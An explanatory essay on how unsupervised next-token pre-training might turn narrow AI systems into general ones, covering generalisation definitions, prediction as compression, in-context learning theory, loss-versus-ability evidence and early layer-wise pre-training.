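# Unsupervised pre-training as a route from narrow to general AI, and who saw it coming

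## Narrow agents, generality and what a language model is trained to do

Unsupervised pre-training means training a neural network on a large body of raw data, usually text, before training it for any particular job. Most of today's general-purpose AI systems begin this way. In the 2010s, research teams usually chose one task, collected labelled examples of it, and trained a network to do only that task. Radford, Wu and colleagues called these networks "narrow experts rather than competent generalists" in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the 2019 paper that introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-2. Systems for captioning photographs, answering questions about a passage or classifying images did well on test items that resembled their training data, but often behaved erratically on more varied inputs.

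Radford and colleagues suspected that networks generalised poorly in large part because each was trained on a single task with data from a single domain. Training on many tasks at once looked like the natural remedy, but the two most ambitious attempts up to then had combined only 10 and 17 pairs of dataset and objective. If each pair counts as one example from which a network might learn to handle tasks in general, and networks need hundreds to thousands of examples to generalise well, then this approach requires hundreds or thousands of labelled datasets. Radford and colleagues thought it would be very hard to build that many, so they turned to unlabelled web text instead.

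Agents, meaning systems that act to reach goals, had the same problem. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained networks to play seven Atari video games from the pixels on the screen, and the networks outscored an expert human on three of them. The network design, learning algorithm and settings were the same for every game. But as Plaat (2026) notes in the textbook *Learning to Play*, a network trained for one game could not play another well. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, distinguish reusing a learning algorithm from reusing trained weights, the numbers inside a network that training adjusts. Mnih and colleagues reused only the algorithm. A narrow agent, then, is competent only in the task or environment it was trained on.

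### How new is new?

*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) roughly defines generalisation as the successful transfer of knowledge and strategies from past experience to new experience. How demanding this is depends on how much the new experience differs from the past.

The easiest test uses new examples of the same kind. For decades researchers shuffled a dataset, trained a model on one part and tested it on the rest. For example, a classifier passes this test if it learns to tell cats from dogs using thousands of labelled photographs, then correctly sorts new photographs from the same collection.

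A harder test keeps the task but changes the distribution, meaning the kind of input. For example, a translation system trained on clean, edited prose might have to translate posts from an internet forum. Hupkes and colleagues cite many studies in which scores fell when the genre, topic or domain changed, and others in which a model with excellent scores on shuffled data turned out to rely on simple shortcuts. Scores on GLUE, a popular suite of language tests, rose from between 60 and 70 to above 90 in less than a year, even as researchers kept reporting such failures.

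The most demanding test uses an entirely new task, which for the Atari networks would be an unfamiliar game. For agents that work through text, *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) distinguishes unseen tasks in a familiar environment from environments not used in training. It measures performance in unfamiliar environments by training agents in one environment and testing them in the others.

These borders are less firm than they look. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that an agent facing unseen levels of a familiar game shows only "local" generalisation, because the levels are new samples from a known source. He calls generalisation "broad" when a system can handle a whole category of tasks without further human help, such as a robot that can make coffee in any kitchen. "Extreme" generalisation is the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract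 features with earlier ones.

Pre-training on huge datasets blurs the borders further, because it becomes hard to say which inputs lie outside the training distribution. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem with a toy case, adding typos to machine-written stories that were expected to contain no spelling mistakes. The typos were almost certainly new to a model trained only on the original stories, but nobody can be that sure about what is new to a model trained on much of the web.

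Transfer is a narrower term than generalisation. It means better performance, or faster learning, on one task because of training on another. To show that the earlier training caused the improvement, an experimenter has to compare the system with one that lacked that training.

### Breadth of skill and efficiency of learning

What would it take for an agent to count as general? Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, surveyed definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and boiled them down to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then made the phrase exact. An agent, written π, sends actions to an environment, written μ. The environment returns observations and a reward, a number that indicates how good the agent's situation is. Let V be the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, capped at 1. The agent's universal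 intelligence is a weighted sum over environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward does not exceed the cap. K(μ) is the complexity of the environment μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count the most, but no environment has zero weight.

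Legg and Hutter's example of a specialist is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. It earns a high reward in one fairly complex environment and very little in any other, so its total is tiny. A crude program that records which actions earned reward after which observations, and picks the best-looking action nine times out of ten, would outrank it. They add that Kasparov would still be a very strong player if the rules of chess were changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers had reworked it. Nobody can compute the measure exactly, because no procedure finds the shortest program in every case, but it is useful as a precise definition of breadth.

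Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by skill, even skill across many tasks. A developer can increase a system's skill by building in knowledge or supplying more training data, and the score does not show how the skill was obtained. When a person plays chess well, we infer a general ability to learn, since nobody is born knowing chess. We can't infer the same about a chess program. Chollet argues that testing on many known tasks does not solve this problem, because developers can prepare for every one of them, and he lists pre-training among the ways to do so. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it started with and how much experience it has had.

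Legg and Hutter's formula also favours quick learners, since a slow agent can lose reward while it learns. But unlike Chollet's definition, it doesn't take into account anything that happened before the test began. A model trained on trillions of words that then copes with a thousand different tasks would do well on breadth but might still do badly on efficiency.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticizes both definitions, arguing that performance-based ones risk being so loose that existing systems pass trivially, and that Chollet's risks measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle. The *GPT-5 mini* page of Epoch AI's model tracker lists top scores on those puzzles, the ARC benchmarks, of 99% on the first version and 96% on the second. But even a perfect score isn't enough to judge a model by Chollet's definition without knowing how much training went into it.

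### Where the learning signal comes from

Machine learning has three main branches, and the easiest way to tell them apart is to ask what a network learns from.

In supervised learning, people label every example with the right answer, such as "cat" for a photograph of a cat or a French translation for an English sentence. The network guesses, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the right answer more probable. The labels provide a rich training signal, but someone has to pay for them.

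In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from occasional numerical rewards, without being told which actions are right. In the Atari experiments the reward was the change in the game score, which Mnih and colleagues simplified to plus one, zero or minus one during training. They describe the reward signal as often sparse, noisy and delayed, with up to thousands of time steps between an action and its reward. The agent's behaviour also determines which data it collects, so an agent that plays poorly may never reach the parts of a game it would learn most from.

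Unsupervised learning uses raw data with no labels and no reward. For text, the usual method is to train the network to predict what comes next. Many researchers prefer the name self-supervised learning, because the data already contain the answers. A page of five hundred words provides roughly five hundred prediction problems.

### Predicting the next token

A language model works with tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. GPT-2 used byte-pair encoding, which starts from the 256 possible values of a byte and repeatedly merges pairs that often occur together. A common word ends up as a single token, while a rare one stays in several pieces, and any string can be written in tokens. Radford and colleagues noticed that the plain method wasted vocabulary space on near-duplicates such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?", so they stopped it from merging letters with punctuation.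 GPT-2 had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. OpenAI's *gpt oss* model card gives 201,088 for a more recent system.

The model's job is to assign a probability to every token in the vocabulary as the possible next one, given the tokens so far. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text:

$$p(s_1,\dots,s_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(s_i\mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})$$

Pre-training repeats one step an enormous number of times. The training program takes a stretch of text, has the model assign probabilities to the next token at each position, compares them with the token that actually came next, and adjusts all the weights slightly to make that token more probable. GPT-2 was trained on about 8 million documents from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and others had voted up. The model described in OpenAI's *gpt oss* card was trained on trillions of tokens. The resulting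 model, before any further training, is called a base model.

The network that makes the predictions is usually a transformer. It turns each token into a list of numbers (1,600 of them in the largest GPT-2) and passes the lists through a stack of layers, 48 in that model. Each layer runs many operations called attention in parallel. For every position, each operation calculates how relevant the earlier positions are and mixes in information from them in proportion to their relevance. At the word "it", for example, the model can draw on the noun that "it" refers to. A small network then processes each position separately. After the final layer, the model converts the output into probabilities for the next token.

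One of the two ways to get a base model to do a particular job is fine-tuning, which continues the training on a smaller set of examples of the wanted behaviour and so changes the weights. Fine-tuning is part of post-training, which covers everything after pre-training and in current systems includes a large amount of reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, describes reinforcement learning in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* as the second stage of training, which teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants.

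Prompting doesn't change the model's weights. The user writes a text whose natural continuation is the answer. Radford and colleagues explain that a system for one task needs only the probability of an output given an input, while a general system needs that probability given both an input and a task, because the same English sentence could be translated, summarized or replied to. The task, input and output can all be written as one sequence of text, such as the words "translate to french", then an English text, then a French one. If the model is given the first two parts, predicting the next tokens amounts to translating.

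### Loss and perplexity

The standard measure of how well a model predicts is cross-entropy loss, the average surprisal of the tokens that actually came next. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2.

Suppose a model gives the two tokens that come next in a text probabilities of 0.25 and 0.5. The loss on the first token is 2 bits, because 0.25 is one half squared, and the loss on the second is 1 bit. The loss on the text is the average, 1.5 bits. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of this loss, or about 2.8, which means that on average the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.8 equally likely options. A model that always gave the true token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Researchers often use natural logarithms instead, which turns the loss of 1.5 bits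 into about 1.04 "nats" and leaves the perplexity unchanged. They also call the loss log-perplexity.

An ideal compression scheme that used the model's probabilities would store a token with probability 0.25 in 2 bits and a token with probability 0.5 in 1 bit. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) therefore treats training a predictor and training a compressor as the same thing. Pachocki, who is chief scientist at OpenAI, argues in the essay that AI developers should use perplexity as a shared measure of progress.

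On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, perplexity per word fell from well above 100 in the mid-1990s to 20.5 by 2020, according to Hupkes and colleagues, or from more than 6.6 bits per word to about 4.4. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed figures for 13 base models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5 (2022), all tested on the same held-out text from OpenAI's codebase. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Such comparisons need the same test text and the same unit, because loss per word is larger than loss per word fragment. Radford and colleagues corrected for differences in tokens by adding up a model's loss over a whole dataset and dividing by the number of words, characters or bytes.

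A low loss on held-out text from the same source as the training data shows that a model generalises to new examples, which is the weakest kind of generalisation. It does not directly show that the model can do a task it was not trained for, let alone that an agent built on the model could navigate an unfamiliar environment. Does prediction at a large enough scale produce ability that transfers? Did anyone expect it to when game-playing agents had to learn each game from scratch?

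## The argument from predicting text to transferable ability

Pre-training optimises next-token prediction, but its users want other abilities, such as translating letters or repairing programs, and nothing in the training procedure obviously connects the two. In supervised learning the connection is plain, because the network practises the job it will later do. A theorem supports this: if a network makes few errors on its training examples, and there are enough examples for a network of its size, it will make few errors on new examples from the same source. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and for years its chief scientist, described the puzzle of pre-training in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), a conversation whose transcript Alan Thompson edited. He recalled that around 2016 the hard part was seeing that next-token prediction was worth doing at all, and that finding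 data was a lesser problem.

The case for expecting it to work has five premises:

1. Predicting text well is the same as compressing it well.
2. Past a certain point, a model's loss falls only if the model captures what produced the text, including facts about the world, the writers' intentions and the procedures they followed.
3. Text contains demonstrations of very many tasks, so a good predictor learns the probability of an output given both an input and a task.
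4. Users can call up what the model has learned later, by fine-tuning it or by writing a prompt.
5. More data, more parameters and more computation keep lowering the loss.

If all five premises are true, enlarging a next-token predictor produces a system that can do many things nobody trained it to do. Premise 1 is mathematics, and nobody disputes it. The other four are claims about text and real networks, and any of them could be false.

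### Premise 1: prediction is compression

In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved that probability sets a limit on how short a code can be. The ideal code gives probable texts short descriptions and improbable ones long descriptions. For a text x of n tokens, the ideal length in bits is

$$L(x)=-\log_2 p(x)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}-\log_2 p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

where the last term is the surprisal of the token at position t, given all the tokens before it. Dividing the sum by n gives the loss that pre-training minimises. He (2026), in *tufazip*, gives a handy rule: doubling the probability of the token that actually comes next saves exactly one bit.

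Arithmetic coding comes within a couple of bits of the ideal. Suppose a message has two tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.25 and the second, once the first is known, a probability of 0.5. The encoder divides the range from 0 to 1 into one slice for every token in the vocabulary, each as wide as that token's probability. Say the first token's slice runs from 0.5 to 0.75. The encoder divides this slice in the same way, and the second token's slice is the lower half, from 0.5 to 0.625. Any number in that final slice identifies the whole message. In binary, all of those numbers begin with 0.100, so the encoder sends the digits 100. That is three bits, which matches the formula (two for the first token and one for the second). A receiver with the same model can reconstruct the slices and recover the tokens.

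Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, used this method to turn Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, into a compressor. It reduced a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 8.3% of their original size, where the standard program gzip managed 32.3%. The surprise came with other kinds of data. Chinchilla's training data were almost entirely text, yet it compressed small greyscale patches of photographs to 48.0% and recorded speech to 21.0%. PNG, a format made for images, reached 58.5% on the photographs, and the audio format FLAC reached 30.3% on the speech. (Those are the figures in the table of results. The abstract has even lower ones for Chinchilla, 43.4% and 16.4%.)

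Delétang and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, because Chinchilla's weights stayed fixed while it adapted to the patterns in each stretch of 2,048 bytes. This transfer is modest, since picking up regularities in unfamiliar data doesn't require knowing anything about photographs. But not every text predictor can do even that. A transformer with 3.2 million parameters, trained only on Wikipedia, compressed Wikipedia well, to 17.0% of its original size, but more than doubled the size of the images and the speech. It differed from Chinchilla in both size and training data, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the two mattered.

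All of these percentages leave out the size of the model, which matters a great deal because a program that already contained a novel could "compress" it to almost nothing. When Delétang and colleagues counted Chinchilla's weights, its result on Wikipedia rose from 8.3% to about 14,000%. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, ran a similar comparison on news articles published a year after the release of the models he tested, and so very unlikely to be in their training data. The smallest model, with 600 million parameters, used 0.80 bits per byte, compared with 3.03 for gzip. He estimated that it would have to compress about 2.88 gigabytes of such text before the savings made up for the size of its weights and it overtook zstd, a stronger conventional program.

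The sender can avoid transmitting the network's weights at all. The sender and receiver start with identical random networks and train them in lockstep, using each passage as training data once it has been sent, so the receiver can rebuild the weights itself. The total length of the message is the sum of the losses during training, or the area under the training curve. He's program combines this method with a small network trained beforehand, and it compressed a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 105.39 million bytes with everything counted. By this measure, a network that learns quickly beats one that ends up equally good but learns slowly. So the strictest form of compression, unlike the final loss of a finished model, rewards something close to what Chollet means by intelligence, the efficient acquisition of skill.

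### Premise 2: what a model must learn to predict better

Sutskever's best-known illustration is a detective novel, which he described in a conversation with NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the day after OpenAI launched GPT-4 (NVIDIA, *AI Opener*, 2023). The novel is long, with a complicated plot, many characters and scattered clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and announces the murderer's name, which the reader has to predict. Grammar narrows the choice to names, and counting who appears most often narrows it a bit further, but a reader has to follow the plot to do much better. Sutskever concluded that predicting such words better and better requires more and more understanding of the text. He said that text is "a projection of the world" and that a network that compresses it well enough ends up representing the process that produced it.

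The example also bears on whether a system trained on human writing can surpass the writers. In an interview with Sutskever, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that next-token prediction might only match human performance, and Sutskever disagreed. Predicting a text can require abilities that writing it did not. A detective novelist decides who committed the crime and then plants the clues, while a predictor has to identify the culprit from the clues alone, which is harder. Similarly, researchers reporting an experiment look up the result in their own data, while a predictor has to infer it.

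In a 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning*, Sutskever tried to turn this intuition into a theory of unsupervised learning. In his argument, file X is a very large collection of unlabelled text, and file Y holds the data for some task that people care about. A good compressor that handles both files together will use patterns in X to shorten Y, so the joint result is smaller than the combined size of the files compressed separately. The saving measures how much structure the files share. For example, if X is a library of French novels and Y is a set of French exam answers, the compressor can reuse the spelling and grammar patterns it found in the novels instead of encoding them again for the exams.

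Sutskever uses Kolmogorov complexity to describe how much the best possible learner could get out of the unlabelled data X. Kolmogorov complexity, the K in Legg and Hutter's formula, is the length of the shortest program that outputs some data. The conditional version, written K(Y|X), is the length of the shortest program that outputs Y when the program may also read X. If X contains most of what is needed to produce Y, the program can be very short. No other method can do better by more than the length of its own code, because the shortest program can contain a copy of that method and run it. A learner that reached K(Y|X) would therefore have used everything in X that could help with the task.

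Like Legg and Hutter's measure, K(Y|X) is impossible to compute exactly. Sutskever connected the theory to practice by treating a large neural network as a small computer. Training adjusts the network's weights to search through the programs it can run. Bigger networks can represent more programs, so he argued that they come closer to the ideal compressor. He pointed to iGPT, a 2020 OpenAI experiment in which a transformer trained to predict the next pixel of an image learned features useful for classifying images.

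The theory applies to real networks only by analogy, because no theorem shows that training finds anything close to the shortest program. Having no regret also doesn't guarantee a gain. If X were random noise, even the ideal learner would get no help from it. The theory establishes that a perfect compressor would use whatever is useful in the text. Premise 2 adds that real networks do so too, at losses they can actually reach.

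That further claim faces an obvious objection: shallow statistics predict most text nearly as well as understanding does. Spelling, grammar, the topic of the page and the names already mentioned go a very long way. A small calculation shows how little is left over. Suppose that one token in 1,000 depends on a sum, such as the final digit of "47 + 38 = 85". A model that recognises that a digit must come next, but can't add, gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1. A model that can add gives the right digit 0.9. The surprisal of that token falls from 3.32 bits to 0.15, but the average loss falls by only

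$$\frac{1}{1000}\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.1}\approx 0.003\ \text{bits}$$

For a model with a loss of 3 bits per token, that is an improvement of about 0.1%. A large gain in ability, such as going from guessing at sums to getting them nearly always right, can therefore be hard to see on a chart of average loss.

The calculation also suggests that training may reach such abilities late. Each training step changes the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss most, and early on, learning common words and grammar lowers it far more than learning arithmetic. A skill that lowers the loss by only 0.003 bits may not appear until the more common errors have shrunk, or until somebody builds a network with spare capacity. Difficulty also affects the order, since a model can learn an easy pattern before a hard one that would lower the loss more. Still, a critic who tests a model early may be right that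 it has learned only shallow statistics, while its successors may go on to learn more.

A model could also save the same 0.003 bits by memorising more footballers' birthplaces, and the average loss would be the same either way. So the premise holds only in a weaker form. Once the shallow gains run out, only deeper ones remain, but nobody can tell from the loss alone where that point is for any particular skill.

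### Can form alone teach meaning?

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, attack the same premise on different grounds. They define meaning as the relation between a linguistic form, such as a string of words, and what the speaker intends to communicate. Because a language model trains only on forms, and not on the intent behind them, they conclude that no amount of text could teach it meaning.

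In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands or anything on them, but it is very good at statistics, and in time it can predict what each person will reply. One day it cuts the cable and poses as one of them. It gets through the small talk, but when the other person is attacked by a bear and asks for help making a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't give any useful help because it doesn't know what bears and sticks are.

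The objection depends heavily on how Bender and Koller define meaning. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) points out that under their usage, a translation system that built a rich internal model of the world from language alone, and consulted it when translating, would still count as working without meaning. Read this way, the argument implies little about what a model will be able to do, and it yields no strong prediction about models also trained on images or labelled examples. For transferable ability, the useful part of the objection is the narrower claim behind the bear example, that some things a competent agent needs never leave a trace in text.

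Sutskever replies that text contains more information about the world than one might think. He says that networks trained only on text will report that red is closer to orange than to blue, even though understanding colours would seem to require sight. He sees no sharp line between what text can and cannot teach, and speaks of an exchange rate in which a lesson that is hard to learn from a few billion words may be easy to learn from trillions. The colour example has some experimental support. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) cites work by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, who found that language models' internal arrangement of words for colours and directions largely matches the real relations between those colours and directions.

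*Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) answers Bender and Koller with a proof. It starts from the idea that people write for a purpose, which affects which sentences they put together. Someone who has just written "she owns a dog" is unlikely to add "she owns an animal", since the reader already knows. A perfect model of how people write would therefore contain enough information to recover which sentences imply which others. The proof assumes speakers who follow fixed rules of truthfulness or economy, and a model that predicts them perfectly. The paper adds that in practice the method works from raw word counts only for very short sentences. The proof shows that at least this part of meaning can in principle be learned from text alone, but leaves open how much of it a real network recovers.

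The newest version of the objection concedes more about what these systems can do, but maintains that text alone can't fully teach them what speakers intend. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) examines what any system could learn from text separated from the situations in which people used it, however much text it had. "It's cold in here" may be a complaint, a request to shut the window or praise for a new air conditioner. If the text doesn't show which, more text of the same kind won't either. The paper proves that systems trained this way end up with impoverished representations of what speakers intend. It also notes that the most capable language models no longer train on text alone, and treats this as support for Bender and Koller. The developers' decision doesn't settle the matter, since Sutskever gives a more mundane reason for adding images: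 a model that can see is more useful.

### Premise 3: the tasks inside documents

Much of what people write is a record of somebody doing a task. Bilingual websites set a French sentence beside the English one, exam papers come with answer keys, and programmers describe a function in a comment before they write it. To predict the second half of such a document, a model has to work out which task it is and then do it, or do something that gives the same answer. Radford and colleagues expected a large enough language model to learn both steps, simply because doing so improves its predictions.

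*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) works out conditions under which a model can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. In one example, the prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger successor to GPT-2, gives the highest probability to "Polish", although nobody trained it to learn from examples.

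Their explanation starts from the fact that documents hang together. Each has what they call a latent concept, a hidden property that shapes everything in it. A short biography, for instance, tends to go from name to nationality to occupation. A model that infers the concept from the first few sentences will predict the later ones better, so pre-training rewards this kind of inference. A prompt then triggers it:

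$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\int p(\text{output}\mid\text{concept},\text{prompt})\;p(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt})\;d(\text{concept})$$

The model's prediction is an average over all the concepts in its training data, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt. Each example in the prompt shifts the weights. If every example is twice as probable under the right concept as under a rival, ten examples improve the odds in favour of the right one about a thousandfold. Soon a single concept dominates, and the model behaves as though it had learned the task.

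Most of the proof deals with the fact that prompts don't look like documents. In a biography, "German" might come before "physicist" but is unlikely to come before "Mahatma Gandhi", so the joins between examples are improbable under every concept and could mislead the inference. Xie and colleagues prove that, as the number of examples grows, predictions become as accurate as they can be, provided each example supplies more evidence about the concept than the joins take away. Longer examples make this condition easier to meet.

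The theorem assumes that a simple random process, a hidden Markov model, generates the documents, and that the concept fixes how this process moves from one state to the next. It also assumes that the language model has learned the distribution of pre-training text exactly, and that the concept behind the prompt is one of those behind the pre-training data. To see what happens in actual networks, Xie and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial documents from five concepts, about 10 million tokens in all, and trained small models on them. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt, as the theory predicts. In-context learning failed when all the training documents came from one concept. It also failed when they were random sequences, which contained every possible pair of neighbouring tokens but lacked structure.

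It also failed when the prompts came from concepts absent from the pre-training data. This is the most important result for anyone hoping that pre-training would make narrow agents general. On this account, a prompt selects a task from those the model already has, so an agent in a truly new environment would get no help. But a toy world of five concepts may exaggerate the problem. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might cope with some unseen concepts by recombining familiar parts, for example by applying a known operation like copying or reordering to new content. If the model learned its tasks from the web, many new tasks could be recombinations of them. Theorists have since relaxed some of the assumptions. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes one analysis in which the upper bound on error shrinks in proportion to the length of the prompt.

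### Premise 4: getting the ability out

A base model can have a skill without using it. Sutskever says that pre-training doesn't specify the behaviour people want. It trains a network to continue a random piece of internet text, and a plausible continuation of a question may be another question. He says fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then train the model how to behave, without adding new knowledge.

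Why should a skill learned for prediction be available for anything else? Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, gave an answer for one family of tasks, sorting texts into categories. Their idea is that these tasks are sentence completion in disguise. To find out whether a film review is favourable, add the words "This movie is" and compare the probabilities of "good" and "boring" as the next word. They call a task natural if a simple weighted sum of the true next-word probabilities can solve it, and for natural tasks they prove that

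$$\text{task loss}\;\le\;\tau+\sqrt{\frac{2B^2\varepsilon}{\gamma}}$$

Here ε is the gap between the model's loss and the lowest loss any model could achieve. τ is the loss that would remain on the task even with perfect next-word probabilities, and B is the largest weight that the sum may put on any word. γ measures how well the pre-training text covers the texts in the task, from nearly 0 for poor coverage to 1 for a perfect match. As the model predicts better, ε shrinks and the guarantee on the task tightens, but slowly, because halving the second term requires dividing ε by four.

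They tested the idea on a small version of GPT-2 with sentences from film reviews. A simple classifier that used the model's probabilities for at most 30 chosen words judged 82.6% of the sentences correctly, and adding a prompt raised this to 85.4%. Fine-tuning the whole model gave 91.4% without the prompt and 92.3% with it. So most of the ability to judge a review was already present in the model's next-word predictions.

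The guarantee is weakest for tasks whose texts are rare in the pre-training data, which is where the argument most depends on it. Suppose a task's texts make up a thousandth of the data. As Saunshi and colleagues note, all of the model's remaining error could fall on them, which would make the error there 1,000 times the average. If the model that can't add predicts everything else perfectly, its ε is about 0.0023 nats and γ is 0.001. Even with B at 1, its smallest useful value, the second term is about 2.1. A classifier that never commits itself to an answer has a task loss of 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing about sums, even though the model's average loss is almost perfect. The theorem also covers only classification, and writing a program or steering an agent through fifty steps is not a weighted sum of next-word probabilities.

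Experiments confirm that loss doesn't determine ability. Xie and colleagues trained small models on their artificial documents and measured how accurately the models learned from examples in the prompt. A 12-layer and a 16-layer transformer, both with a loss of 1.33, scored 81.2% and 84.7%, a difference well within the margin of error. An LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, had a slightly worse loss of 1.35 but scored 95.8%. Xie and colleagues suspect that the LSTM happened to resemble the process that generated the data. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reports that larger models outperformed smaller ones on other tasks even when their pre-training losses were equal. It also describes pairs of models with the same design and loss, one of which transferred better than the other. Something about how training arrives at a solution therefore affects transfer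 without changing the loss.

Sutskever has become more critical of the outcome. In a second interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he said that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called it a fundamental problem. This is compatible with his earlier argument, which was about what prediction teaches in the limit, but it means the theory's leading advocate doesn't think real models have reached that limit.

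### Premise 5: does the loss keep falling?

So far the loss has kept falling. Researchers have fitted formulas called scaling laws to the decline, and OpenAI's record of its own base models shows that it continued into 2026. But it can't go on forever, because text is partly random. Nobody can predict the exact wording of the next sentence in someone's email, however well they understand that person. The lowest achievable loss is therefore above zero, and a model can improve only by closing the gap between its loss and that floor. How much ability it gains depends on what the gap consists of. If models learn common words and grammar first, the gap that remains near the floor should consist more and more of names, sums and final steps of proofs, and each further hundredth of a bit may add more ability than the last.

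### Loss and test scores in real models

In theory, models with the same loss can differ in ability, so it matters how closely loss and ability are correlated in practice. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, studied 31 publicly available models from different organisations. They measured how many bits per character each model needed to encode recent text it was unlikely to have seen, and compared this with its average score on tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics. The 19 general-purpose models took all 12 tests, while the specialised models took only those in their own field.

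Average scores rose in nearly a straight line as bits per character fell, with a correlation of −0.93 overall and around −0.95 within each of the three fields. Scores typically lay about 3 percentage points from the line. The models differed in size, design, vocabulary and training data, so the relation wasn't limited to one family of models improving with size. Huang and colleagues tested base models with only instructions or a few examples in the prompt, so the models could use these skills without fine-tuning.

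The choice of models favours a strong correlation, however. Huang and colleagues included only well-trained models, and warn that the relation may not hold for models in which the tested abilities have yet to appear. They left Alibaba's Qwen models out of the mathematics result after finding signs that those models had been trained on test questions. A correlation among finished models also cannot show that better prediction caused the better scores, since a developer with more money can improve both.

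The choice of text also mattered. Huang and colleagues used web pages for the knowledge tests, code for the coding tests and mathematical papers for the mathematics tests. When they paired mathematics tests with web pages, or knowledge tests with code, the relation was much weaker. This fits the more modest view that predicting a certain kind of text well goes with doing well at tasks of that kind. If good compression reflected a single general faculty, the kind of text should have mattered less.

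A year later, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) repeated the coding comparison with newer models in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* and found no clear relation, linear or otherwise. Part of the problem was that the tests did not always capture what the models could do. On one coding test, the researchers could extract no code from 136 of StarCoder2-3B's answers. They briefly trained every model on just under 5,000 examples of a kind it had already seen in pre-training, to teach it the expected format. The number of StarCoder2-3B answers without extractable code fell to 1.

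With the format problem removed and a wider set of programming languages and tasks, a strong relation reappeared, but as a curve. Bits per character now correlated at −0.956 with the logarithm of the score. Xuyang and colleagues think the earlier straight line was probably one stretch of this curve. On a straight line, equal cuts in bits per character add the same number of points. On the curve, they multiply the score by the same factor, so for these models the same cut added more points when the model was already better at prediction.

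## Pre-training as a source of reusable features, 2006 to 2018

Pre-training began as a way to get deep networks to learn at all. Its first users wanted networks that were better at reading handwritten digits, and they pre-trained each network for that one task. Over the next twelve years, researchers continued to train first on unlabelled data and then on labelled data, but they carried more and more of what the network learned in the first stage into the second. By 2018 they were reusing a whole language model on a dozen tasks.

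### Starting weights for deep networks

Training a network with many layers is difficult because the lower layers have to supply useful input to the upper ones, but what counts as useful depends on the upper layers, which start out random. According to *Representation Learning*, a chapter of the 2016 textbook *Deep Learning* by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, most researchers before 2006 thought deep networks were practical only with special designs, such as convolutional networks, which reuse one small filter all over an image.

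Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, got around the problem by training one layer at a time. The first layer looks at images of digits. Each of its units switches on or off depending on the pixels, and the layer then tries to rebuild the pixels from its units. Training changes the weight between pixel i and unit j according to

$$\Delta w_{ij}\;\propto\;\langle v_i h_j\rangle_{\text{data}}-\langle v_i h_j\rangle_{\text{reconstruction}}$$

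where v is 1 if the pixel is on, h is 1 if the unit is on, and the angle brackets denote an average. If the two are on together more often with real images than with the layer's own reconstructions, the weight between them goes up. No labels enter into it. Once the first layer has learned, the program freezes its weights and uses its outputs as the data for the next layer, and so on upwards. Only then does a slower procedure fine-tune all the layers together.

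A network with three hidden layers and about 1.7 million weights misclassified 1.25% of the 10,000 test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Its top layer had also learned the digits' labels. The best conventionally trained networks with no built-in knowledge of images misclassified 1.5%, or 25 more images. The difference was small, but few people had managed to train a network of this kind.

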